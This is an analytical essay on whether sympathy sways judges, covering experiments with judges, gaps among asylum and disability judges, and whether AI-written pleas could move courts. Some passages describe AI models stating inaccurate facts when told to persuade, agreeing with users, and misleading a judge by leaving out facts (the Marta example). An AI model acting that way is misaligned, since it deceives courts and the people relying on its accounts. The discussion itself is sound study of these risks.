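Judges reading a one-page case have little time to reconsider their first reaction, so other researchers have given judges more to read. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) used an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had given supplies to forces that committed war crimes, and the question was whether convicting him required proof that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Thirty-one U.S. federal judges had 55 minutes with the briefs for both sides, the agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one precedent.

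Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Half the judges received a precedent favouring conviction, and the rest received one favouring acquittal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

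With about 15 judges per defendant, the margin of error is around 30 points either way, so the true effect could be far smaller than 45 points. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it, an odd result that may be due to the small sample. They also doubt that remorse was wholly irrelevant, because a judge might take it as a sign that the defendant had never intended the crimes. The two defendants differed in nationality too, which matters in a case about an ethnic war. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so judges could lawfully ignore it.

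A larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), supports the same conclusion. In it, 299 judges from seven countries decided a war-crimes appeal under similar conditions. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than the effect of the defendant's legally irrelevant attributes.

The main contrary result comes from a preregistered experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The driver's friend, a passenger, was terribly injured, and a court had valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. The researchers made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic, with contrasts such as paramedic and drug dealer. They found no evidence that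 this affected the rulings.

However, the experiment was too small to show that sympathy had no effect. The breakdown of rulings in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) implies that judges applied the cap about 46% of the time when the driver was the sympathetic party and about 24% of the time when the passenger was, weighting all versions of the case equally. The gap is in the direction expected if sympathy influenced the judges. Its confidence interval runs from −9 to 52 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect, with the 16-point effect in the immigration case, and with the 45-point effect in the war-crimes appeal.

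The judges also applied the cap in only 31% of cases, when the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that they thought it unjust to limit any victim's compensation. That may be a moral view rather than sympathy, but the experiment cannot separate the two, because the passenger's injuries were gruesome in every version.

These rulings also bear on the idea that sympathy matters only where the law is unclear. Wistrich and colleagues favour this explanation of their results but did not test it, since all their cases were hard. Klerman and Spamann gave some judges a firm rule from Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others got a looser standard from South Dakota, which applies the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. If sympathy mattered only where the law is unclear, the gap should have been larger under the standard. Instead,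 it was about 45 points under the rule and roughly zero under the standard. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not support the view that clear law prevents sympathy from affecting rulings.

### Training and experience

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war-crimes appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools and found that they resisted sympathy better than judges did. The students followed the precedent and were not noticeably moved by the defendant, and an AI model that Posner and Saran tested later did the same. This is evidence against the idea that legal training protects people from sympathy. Perhaps students treat a case as an exam with a right answer, while years of deciding real people's cases teach judges to look for a just outcome.

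Experience does seem to help against political bias. In *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, 253 judges were as divided as the public over issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana, but they agreed with one another on legal cases that split the public along political lines. Law students were nearly as biased as the public, according to Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers*. So students did better than judges with a sympathetic defendant and worse with a political dispute. Judges may find it easier to notice that a case is political than that they like the defendant.

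Experience may also make judges suspicious of apologies. *Contrition in the Courtroom* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2013) reports another six experiments by the team behind the six cases, with 996 judges, on settlements, bankruptcy, traffic offences and crime. It concludes that apologising to a judge usually achieves nothing and sometimes backfires, although it helped in some criminal cases. It describes a real defendant, Edward Oberwise, who apologised in court for sexual misconduct with minors. The judge replied that he was only sorry he "got caught" and gave him a long prison term.

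Lay participants in the experiments by Kahhale and colleagues reacted very differently, cutting the sentence by about 44% after reading a remorseful statement. The cases were not the same, but judges also hear many more apologies than other people do and know what defendants hope to gain. Horvat's regret may have had more effect because it appeared among the agreed facts, along with years of reconciliation work, rather than as a plea for mercy. Judges also seem to misjudge what influences them. They say that remorse affects their rulings and sympathy does not, but the experiments give reason to doubt both claims.

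### Evidence from real cases

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't hold the law and evidence constant, and they rarely know how a judge felt about a party, so they usually look at whether judges favour people like themselves or their families. In *Do Judges Favor Their Own Ethnicity and Gender*, Chen, Siddiqi and colleagues (2021) found that Kenyan judges favoured defendants of their own gender and ethnic group, with no clear pattern for plaintiffs.

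*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews similar work from the United States. In one study of racial harassment claims, plaintiffs won 42% of the time before Black judges and 21% of the time before white judges, and both groups of judges were more favourable to plaintiffs of their own race. In another, by Glynn and Sen, federal judges with at least one daughter were 7% more likely to side with women in cases about gender, such as sexual harassment claims, but ruled no differently in other cases. That study is a good natural experiment because the sex of a child is mostly chance. But the effect may not be distortion, since a father may have learned from his daughter what harassment is like and so understand the evidence better.

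*Are domestic war crimes trials biased?* examines Serbian war-crimes judgments from 1999 to 2019 and reports no evidence of ethnic bias. However, judges gave Serb paramilitaries harsher sentences than Serbs who had fought for the state, and described the paramilitaries' violence at greater length and more graphically. The researchers interpret this as a way of deflecting blame from the state. A judge may therefore be harsh or lenient for reasons that have little to do with liking the defendant.

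None of this work measures how often sympathy changes a result. Rachlinski and Wistrich warn that no study gives a usable estimate of how many cases any kind of bias skews. They also warn that scholars tend to look for judges' failings, which makes judges seem worse than they are.

### The judge as a safeguard

The experiments are strong enough to show that a judge sitting alone is not a sufficient safeguard against sympathy. A judge can keep a prejudicial photograph from jurors, but when she decides the case herself, she has to look at the photograph before she can exclude it.

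These studies do not show that juries would do better, because none compared how far sympathy moved judges and ordinary jurors in the same case. Deliberation would not obviously help, since MacCoun's mock jurors favoured the attractive defendant only after discussing the case.

One also cannot apply a gap of 16 or 34 points to real courts. In a real hearing, a prosecutor could question the father's story or remind the judge that his motive is irrelevant. The judge could ask questions, take a week to think and worry about being reversed. In the longer experiments, judges had briefs from both sides and spent nearly an hour reading, which did not clearly remove the effect. But those judges heard no live opponent and were not deciding a real person's fate.

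An appeal is the remaining protection, but it is hard to say how much it helps. Appeal judges usually sit in threes, have more time and do not meet the parties, though the judges in these experiments did not meet the parties either. Wistrich and colleagues tried an early version of the strip-search case on 60 appellate judges in Ohio, replacing the student with a Catholic nun. The judges were less favourable to the nun than to the robber (48% against 63%), but the difference could have been due to chance.

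Appeal courts would also have trouble spotting the problem. The judges in the war-crimes experiment gave ordinary legal reasons for their decisions, and federal appeal courts uphold more than 90% of the rulings they review. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite an estimate that the trial court's decision is final in more than 80% of cases.

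## Estimating the effect in tribunals and agencies

In the 2023 fiscal year, 1,251 judges at the U.S. Social Security Administration closed 376,953 cases, according to the agency's Office of the Inspector General in *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025). Immigration judges made more than 14,000 asylum decisions in June 2026 alone, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) by TRAC, a nonprofit project that publishes immigration data. Both groups of judges work for the executive branch and sit without a jury. Because they decide so many cases, even a small effect of sympathy on their decisions could reach more people than a large effect on juries.

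### How the hearings work

In most states, an applicant for Social Security disability benefits gets two decisions based on written records before any hearing. The hearing generally lasts between 15 minutes and an hour, according to AARP's *What happens at a Social Security disability hearing*. The Social Security Administration normally sends no lawyer to oppose the claim, so the judge questions the claimant and then decides. The courts' rules of evidence do not apply, so a letter from a worried daughter goes into the file without anyone first weighing its probative value against the risk of unfair prejudice.

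In immigration court, a government lawyer argues against the immigrant. The Minneapolis Star Tribune notes that immigrants who cannot afford a lawyer do not get one. Disability claimants more often have a representative. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined about 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015 and found that 89% of claimants had a lawyer or other representative.

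How much a sympathetic presentation can sway a judge depends on what the file contains besides the claimant's own account. An asylum seeker has to show a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. Rogers, Fox and Herlihy (2014) point out in *The importance of looking credible* that applicants normally have little or no supporting evidence, such as witness statements or detention records. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the official believes the applicant.

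The psychology article *Untested assumptions* reports that British immigration judges have said they rely on "common sense and experience" to assess credibility. It describes a judge who disbelieved a man partly because he had sent his wife to safety before his sister, who had been raped. American law explicitly lets judges consider an asylum seeker's demeanour. Narbutas's *The Ring of Truth* argues that denying asylum because of demeanour violates due process.

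Disability law leaves less room for such impressions. The claimant needs a medically determinable impairment that will last at least a year or end in death. SSA then works through five questions in order:

1. Does the claimant already earn more than a set amount?
2. Is the impairment severe?
3. Does it match or equal a condition on SSA's official list?
4. Could the claimant still do their past work?
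5. Could the claimant do other work that exists in significant numbers?

A claimant who reaches the third question and has a listed condition wins, however unlikeable he is. The last two questions need more judgement. For example, the judge may have to decide how long somebody with back pain can sit, which depends partly on how far she believes the claimant's description of the pain. GAO cites SSA figures showing that the share of decisions made at these last two questions rose from 29% in 2000 to 49% in 2014. The list therefore protects claimants in a shrinking share of cases.

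### Differences between judges

Asylum seekers' chances depend heavily on which judge they get. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) compared decisions on applicants of the same nationality within the same office or court. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombians and another in the same building to 88%. Wide gaps remain. TRAC found that in San Francisco, over the six years to August 2025, one judge granted 4.8% of applications and another 97.1%.

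Disability judges differ almost as much. GAO estimated that a typical claim would succeed 42% of the time before a strict judge (at the 5th percentile) and 88% of the time before a generous one (at the 95th). This gap of 46 percentage points remained after GAO adjusted for the claimant's age, impairment, work history and other factors. In 2023, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, individual judges allowed between 6% and 95% of claims. In one office, one judge allowed 91% of claims and another allowed 21%.

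Differences in the cases are unlikely to explain gaps this large. SSA assigns most claims in rotation, and TRAC argues that random assignment within an immigration court should give each judge a similar mix of strong and weak cases. Some judges do hear more detained applicants than others, and GAO had no measure of how severe each claimant's impairment was. Even so, dockets would have to be very uneven to produce rates of 5% and 97%.

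The gaps in grant rates show that officials have a lot of discretion, but not that they use it to reward appealing claimants. Suppose one judge grants 90% of claims, another grants 10%, and neither cares how a claimant comes across. Their rates differ by 80 points even though presentation has no effect. Now suppose two judges each grant half their claims, but on the same evidence both grant 60% to claimants who weep and 40% to those who don't. Their overall grant rates would show no gap, although weeping raises a claimant's chance of success by 20 points.

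The gaps have good explanations other than sympathy. Keith, Holmes and Miller found that judges' policy leanings played the dominant role in asylum decisions, though the law still constrained them. Liberal and conservative judges also responded differently to applicants' characteristics, which leaves some room for sympathy. Schoenholtz and colleagues found that outcomes varied with the judge's gender and previous career.

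Political conditions also matter. Immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, but had granted more than half earlier in Joe Biden's presidency. Turnover explains part of the change, as 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. But TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the six years from 2021. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. New policies, different cases and fear of dismissal could all have contributed, and a loss of sympathy among most of these judges is a much less likely explanation.

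The inspector general asked 27 SSA employees why disability judges differ. Twelve said that judges interpret the same evidence differently, nine mentioned access to healthcare and the amount of medical evidence, and seven mentioned local conditions such as heavy industry. These answers don't rule out sympathy, which could be one reason judges interpret the same evidence differently.

The inspector general also found that SSA's internal appeal body, the Appeals Council, agreed with most of the outlying judges in more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. This is weak evidence about misplaced generosity because, as GAO points out, the agreement rate covers only cases that claimants appealed, and a claimant who wins because the judge pitied her has no reason to appeal. The random sample of successful claims that SSA began to review in 2011 provides better evidence.

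### Distress and credibility

To find out whether an applicant's manner matters, Rogers and colleagues filmed an actor giving the same asylum interview in four ways. He showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as shaking and jumpiness, or behaviour that people associate with lying, or both, or neither. Each of 118 students watched one film and rated how credible he was.

| Actor's behaviour | Students | Average rating (1 = most credible, 10 = least) |
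|---|---|---|
| Signs of PTSD | 31 | 4.51 |
| Signs of lying | 28 | 5.52 |
| Neither | 30 | 5.56 |
| Both | 29 | 6.38 |

Only the difference between the film with signs of PTSD alone and the film with both remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison most relevant to sympathy is between the film with signs of PTSD alone and the film with neither kind of behaviour. Students rated the man about one point more credible when he showed signs of PTSD, but there were so few students that this could be chance.

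The students' comments suggest they were checking whether his emotions fitted his story. Many who saw the neutral film thought he was not distressed enough. This is worrying because trauma leaves some people numb and controlled, so an official who expects tears may disbelieve a truthful applicant.

Bailey (2023), in *Perceived Credibility in an Asylum-Seeking Context*, reused the films with and without signs of PTSD. Some of her 128 participants, all members of the public, also read a page of information about the disorder. Neither the signs of PTSD nor the page made a noticeable difference to the credibility ratings. On a scale where 10 was most credible, the average rating was 7.07 for the man with signs of PTSD and 6.98 for the man without. The margin of error is about two-thirds of a point either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but an effect of a full point looks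 unlikely.

Bailey did find that participants who felt more compassion for the applicant also found him more credible. The correlation was .72, which is very high for this kind of research. It doesn't establish that compassion made him seem more credible, although *Perceived Credibility of Asylum Claimants* (2025), which appears to report the same experiment, describes the result as an affect heuristic "driving judgements". Participants could equally have felt compassion because they believed his story, and one said he had felt nothing because he doubted the applicant from early on. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to raise compassion without giving participants any new reason to believe the applicant.

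Evidence from criminal cases is stronger. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which people found rape complainants who showed distress more credible. However, Rogers and colleagues mention an experiment in which court judges did not show this effect, and suggest that training and experience might override it. Students and online volunteers may therefore be poor substitutes for asylum officials.

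### Other things that claimants cannot help

Experiments have so far found little effect from applicants' appearance. For *An Experimental Test of Stereotype Congruency in Credibility Assessments*, Psych-AID, a research project at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, gave 383 participants a realistic asylum file with a digitally altered photograph. The applicants were claiming asylum because of their sexual orientation, and the photographs made them look more or less like stereotypes of gay men and lesbians. This made no difference to their credibility. In preliminary results from Raitis (2025), making applicants look rich or poor did not change their credibility or their chances of asylum. Raitis wonders whether the AI-generated pictures and short backstories partly explain this.

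Psych-AID participants who thought the applicant had a good moral character were the most likely to believe the claim. Seeming warm made no significant difference, and applicants who seemed competent were, if anything, less credible. These are correlations too, but they suggest that a claimant may gain more from seeming honest than from seeming warm.

Experience can reduce some biases. *Learning to be unbiased*, a study of 4,141 applications to the French asylum office between 1976 and 2016, found that officials favoured Christians over Muslims with similar characteristics but stopped after about a year in the job. Religious bias differs from sympathy, though, and experienced American judges in the forged-visa experiment were no better than new ones at ignoring the sick daughter.

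*Differences in Disability Insurance Allowance Rates* compared success rates for disability benefits across racial and ethnic groups. The gaps shrank substantially among otherwise similar applicants, and most were not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about one extralegal factor, but neither this study nor GAO's model measured a claimant's manner, so whether judges respond to it remains open.

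Telling officials to ignore demeanour may not reduce its influence on their decisions. *The Effect of an 'Appearance, Presentation and Demeanour' Instruction on Credibility* tested such an instruction on 275 laypeople who decided a simulated refugee claim. It had no significant effect on whether they believed the claimant, but those who received it mentioned demeanour less often when they explained their decisions. They may have still relied on demeanour without saying so. If so, the instruction made things worse, because an appeal body can correct only the reasoning it can see.

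### Hearings by video and telephone

If officials respond to emotional contact, claimants who appear by video should do somewhat worse than those who appear in person. This question has become more important since SSA moved to make its expanded use of video and telephone hearings permanent (*Social Security to finalize rules making expanded phone and video hearings permanent*, Government Executive, 2024).

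GAO found that disability claimants who appeared in person were 2.8 percentage points more likely to win than similar claimants who appeared by video. GAO did not design its analysis to establish cause and effect, so the gap may have nothing to do with emotion. It is also much smaller than the 46-percentage-point gap between strict and generous judges.

Ingrid Eagly's *Remote Adjudication in Immigration* (2015) found that detained people who appeared in immigration court by video were more likely to face deportation than those who appeared in person. Judges did not deny the video group's claims at a higher rate, but people on video were less likely to find a lawyer or apply to stay. A video link can evidently harm people without making the judge less sympathetic, so the difference in deportations does not clearly show an effect of emotional contact.

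### What AI-written claims could change

Lawyers already shape claimants' stories to win a judge over. Eastwood (2026) observed American asylum lawyers presenting their clients as coherent, trustworthy protagonists. The judge comes to know the applicant as a literary character, believes that this person "wouldn't lie", and can act as the hero who provides the happy ending. This fits Psych-AID's finding about moral character. An AI could do the same for people without lawyers, although a very polished account might also make the claimant seem competent, which was associated with lower credibility in that experiment.

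Disability claimants with representatives do much better than those without, but sympathy probably explains little of the difference. Representatives get paid only when the claimant wins, so they have reason to choose strong cases, and they help to complete the medical record. GAO found that represented claimants had 2.9 times the odds of success, though its summary describes their success rate as nearly three times higher. If an unrepresented claimant has a 40% chance, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.9 gives odds of 1.93, or a chance of about 66%.

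An AI agent that found a missing scan could likewise turn a losing claim into a winning one without distorting anything. None of the experiments above isolated the effect of an AI making a claimant's account more moving. Official success rates do not show this effect either, because GAO's data end in 2015, before modern chatbots existed, and the figures from TRAC and SSA's inspector general do not separate AI-assisted claims from others.

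AI could also affect decisions by making claims and appeals cheaper to file. If officials then had less time for each one, they might rely more on first impressions. The National Communication Association's *The Role of Nonverbal Behavior in Asylum Interviews and Hearings* reports this concern about asylum judges, who already face a large backlog. GAO offers some evidence against it, since neither a hearing office's backlog nor the number of cases a judge closed was meaningfully related to how often judges allowed claims. But a rushed judge could allow the usual share of claims and still choose the wrong ones.

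## Assessing an AI that writes or argues for a party

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, a document in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and what the court should do about it. People without lawyers have to write their own, and many now use a chatbot to do it. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) reports about 23,000 self-represented cases a year in the U.S. federal civil courts from 2005 to 2022, or 11% of all cases, and 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year, or 16.8%. These counts exclude cases brought by prisoners. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

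Plaintiffs account for almost all of the growth. It is concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work of suing is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. AI is therefore spreading fastest in the kind of lawsuit that offers the most opportunity to tell a sympathetic story.

The number of complaints that an AI helped to write is harder to estimate. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through a commercial detector, which flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of these complaints, so the share among self-represented plaintiffs may well be higher. In state courts, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. Cedar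 News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) reports that the share among self-represented plaintiffs there rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026.

All of these percentages are uncertain. In the Stanford study, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own estimate on filings that cited invented cases, which had almost certainly been prepared with AI.

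Whether AI caused the surge in lawsuits is also in dispute. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to rising household debt and to federal agencies that stopped enforcing consumer and civil rights law. It also notes that self-represented filings climbed after the 2008 financial crisis. In assessing whether AI distorts decisions, the cause of the surge matters less than whether AI-written pleas get different results from other pleas on the same facts.

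### Two hearings

In March 2025, Jerome Dewald, a self-represented plaintiff in an employment dispute, had permission to play a recorded video to a New York appeals court. The smiling young man who began to argue the case in the video turned out to be an AI avatar. Graebe's *AI in the Courtroom* reports that the judges stopped it within seconds. They asked whether Dewald was misleading them and told him to make the argument himself. Dewald later apologised. He told the Associated Press that he had first tried to make a digital copy of himself and had hoped an avatar would spare the court his mumbling and stumbling.

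Dewald seems to have wanted to remove a handicap rather than win pity. Like a lawyer, the AI-generated man in his video was a fluent stranger speaking for someone else. But the judges could not question or discipline him, as they could a lawyer whose identity they knew.

At the second hearing, in East St. Louis, Illinois, in November 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer in another employment case used AI on his phone to answer nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions. In her order of 30 November, she wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court" (Davis, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, 2026). The lawyer told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. Rosenstengel did not sanction him, but she changed her courtroom rules to ban AI during arguments and trials. The ban also covers self-represented litigants, according to Hürriyet Daily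 News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026).

Rosenstengel objected that the lawyer read out answers without checking whether they were accurate or served his client. In New York, the judges objected to being misled. Neither objection concerned sympathy, and a ban on AI at the hearing would do little to limit sympathetic presentation, because a litigant could presumably still use an AI to write the brief and rehearse the argument beforehand.

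### How AI-drafted complaints have fared

There is little sign that AI has helped self-represented litigants win more often, as it should have if it made them much more persuasive. Shah and Levy compared cases that ended within 180 days, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Dismissals rose from 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while outright wins stayed below 1%.

Georgetown Law sees a hint of improvement in the same data, because judgments against self-represented litigants fell from 19% to 13%. But a rise in dismissals, which are also defeats, offset half of that fall, so the combined rate of defeat went from 79% to 76%. These averages could still hide a real benefit from AI. If a fifth of the litigants used AI and it raised their chance of a settlement by ten percentage points, the overall settlement rate would rise by only two points.

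Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tried to identify which litigants had used AI. He scored 12,842 complaints from self-represented litigants on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. He then compared high-scoring complaints with the others, looking only at recent complaints that did not use a court's standard form.

| Outcome in finished cases | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
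|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cited more law but did worse. The difference in wins is too uncertain to support a conclusion, since 6.4% is three plaintiffs out of 47. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, with a margin of error of about five points either way, but it does not show that AI harmed anyone's case. Cohen-Sasson's own explanation, in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, is that AI lets people file weaker cases. Writing a complaint used to take enough effort to deter people, and a lawyer might have told them they had no case. A chatbot removes that effort and tends to agree with its user.

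These figures are also a poor test of sympathy, because nobody measured how moving the complaints were. When judges consider dismissing a case at the start, they generally assume that the plaintiff's facts are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so a heartbreaking story about lawful conduct fails. Extralegal factors seem to matter most in close cases, and few of these were close. The outcomes are still evidence against the idea that fluent, well-cited prose is enough to win over a judge. Finding out whether AI could do more in a close case requires looking separately at each thing an advocate does to make a reader care.

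### Choosing the facts

The simplest way to make a judge sympathise with a party is to tell her something true that she would not otherwise know. In the forged-visa experiment by Wistrich and colleagues, mentioning a sick daughter raised the share of judges who ruled for the defendant by 16 percentage points. A man writing his own plea might leave his daughter out because he is ashamed to beg or thinks the judge will only want to hear about the passport. An AI agent that reads his messages and medical bills could learn about her illness and mention it in the first paragraph.

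An AI can mislead by selecting which facts to include, even if every sentence it writes is true. Suppose an AI is writing for Marta, the delivery driver who hit a cyclist, before her sentencing. It mentions that she supports her sick father but omits that her brother lives with him and does most of the nursing. The judge may lawfully consider hardship to the father, but the omission leads the judge to overestimate it.

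Experiments on political persuasion suggest that AI is good at arguing a case. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They varied the models' size, training and instructions and measured how far people's views moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The most effective instruction was to pack the case with facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw them out about their own experiences, worked less well than the simple instruction.

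So the models' main strength was supplying information rather than stirring feelings, which is mildly reassuring about sympathy. But the information was often wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. An advocate who makes false claims in court is a more familiar problem than one who chooses moving facts, since an opponent can check a false statement but may not notice an omitted fact.

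### Writing with apparent compassion

An AI can also write about suffering as though it cared. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by replies from GPT-4 and from a person. In one experiment, trained crisis-line workers wrote the human replies. On average, participants rated the AI's replies about 16% more compassionate and preferred them 68% of the time. The AI's replies kept an advantage even when participants knew which ones it had written, a result relevant to rules on disclosure.

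The participants assessed an exchange between two other parties, which is roughly a judge's position. But the replies were meant to comfort the person who was suffering, whereas an advocate has to make a third person feel for the client. A reader can find a letter very kind without wanting to shorten the client's sentence. The experiments show that AI can produce a kind tone, but not whether that tone changes decisions.

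The closest evidence on decisions comes from statements of remorse, which softened the laypeople studied by Kahhale and colleagues but rarely the judges studied by Rachlinski and colleagues. AI could make apologies even less useful. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, half are truly remorseful. Without AI, 30 of the remorseful defendants and 10 of the others manage to write a moving letter, so a judge who receives one can be 75% sure that the remorse is real (30 out of 40). With AI, 45 of each group send one, so she can be only 50% sure, the same as if she had not read the letter.

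If the judge knows this, she will stop relying on letters, and the sincere defendant who writes well will lose a way of showing what he feels. If she does not know it, she will keep believing letters as often as before and be too lenient with 45 people who feel no remorse. This second outcome, distortion, seems more likely in the next few years than later, since judges who see dozens of eloquent letters a month will presumably work out where they come from.

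### Tailoring the plea to the judge

Good lawyers learn what a judge cares about. An AI could read everything a judge has published and tailor the plea to that judge, which few self-represented litigants could do.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of tailoring in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people take part in online debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received a few facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time. That means the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher, with a wide confidence interval of 26% to 161%. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over people.

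A clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another do not establish that the groups differ, so these results do not show that tailoring helped. The much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the message added less than one point on their 100-point scale. That study is the better guide to how much a few personal details help.

A judge's record contains far more than a few details. It could show that she is strict about missed deadlines but gives weight to steady employment. Neither study gave a model information that specific. A plea that addresses a judge's known views is often just a relevant plea, and courts have never objected to lawyers who write one. Tailoring distorts a result only if it appeals to something the law excludes from consideration, for instance by dwelling on a litigant's military service because the judge is a veteran.

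### Doing it for everyone

Before AI, the cost of a lawyer's time limited how much care went into each plea. That limit is disappearing for people with and without lawyers. Shah and Levy counted the entries made during the first 180 days of each case on its docket, the court's list of filings and orders. By the spring of 2025, the number of entries had risen by 38% in self-represented cases and by 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers.

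Judges who read many moving accounts may become less sympathetic to them, as they seem to have done with apologies. But having more accounts to read also makes it harder to notice what each one leaves out.

The persuasion and compassion experiments all used outdated models. Current systems may well be more persuasive, so these estimates are better read as a minimum for how much AI can affect a willing reader than as a forecast.

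### From persuasion to adjudication

A judge is not a willing reader in the same sense. In studies of political persuasion, participants usually hear from one persuader and nobody replies. In court, the other side can call the brother who does the nursing as a witness. Participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues did rebut GPT-4, but they were also the people it was meant to persuade. A judge listens to two other people argue and has no position of her own to defend.

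That difference could also make a judge easier to sway on whether Marta is a decent person than a voter is on immigration. People have often held their political opinions for years, while a judge has usually never heard of the litigants. Briefs from both sides also did not clearly protect the judges in the war-crimes appeal from being swayed.

The measures also differ, so a ten-point shift in how strongly people agree with a policy does not imply a shift of ten percentage points in verdicts. A judge who goes from 30% to 40% sure that a claim is valid still rejects it. Such shifts change the outcome only for claims near the threshold for acceptance, and most self-represented claims in federal court seem to be far from it.

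Judges usually have to give reasons, but the same experiment suggests that they can find legal reasons for a decision that sympathy has influenced. A judge who wants to help a litigant may be held back by the lack of a respectable legal ground, and an AI advocate could offer her one by drawing on case law. This is an inference, but it may be the most important way an AI could turn sympathy into a result. The dismissal rates suggest that the AI-written complaints of recent years did not do this well.

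None of these studies gave an AI-written plea to a judge or a mock juror. A direct test would give each judge one plea on the same facts, written by the litigant, a lawyer or an AI. Half the judges would also read a reply from the other side.

Such a test would need nearly 400 judges for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in close cases, and nearly 1,600 to detect a difference of 5 points. Wistrich and colleagues took years to reach about 1,800 judges. Mock jurors are much easier to recruit, so the first good estimates will probably come from them.

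### Who gains

The case for letting people use AI starts with how badly they do without help. About three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that reach American state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford University (2026). ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Wealthy parties already pay lawyers to tell their stories well, and courts don't treat that as distortion. If AI helps poorer parties tell theirs well too, the result should depend less on who can afford a lawyer.

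AI can help people bring cases without a lawyer. Nan Zhong, a software manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son, but none would take the cases. He told Law360 Pulse that AI was "a game changer" for someone with English as a second language and no legal training. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* quotes the argument that policymakers should take account of an imperfect tool if it lets people handle their case at all.

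MacCoun's model of the standard of proof shows when this argument works. If a wealthy defendant's lawyers make a wrongful award seem twice as bad as before, the threshold of proof in a civil case rises from 50% to about 67%. If AI then helps the plaintiff make a wrongful refusal seem twice as bad too, the threshold falls back to 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, which undoes the distortion that the defendant's money created.

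But if the defendant is a company that nobody pities, the threshold starts at 50%, and the plaintiff's AI lowers it to 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. A plaintiff whose evidence makes the claim only 40% likely then wins. The same happens if the opponent doesn't reply, or if there is no opponent, as in most disability hearings. Whether AI narrows a gap or opens a new one depends on how much sympathy the other side attracts, which a court can often tell from the file.

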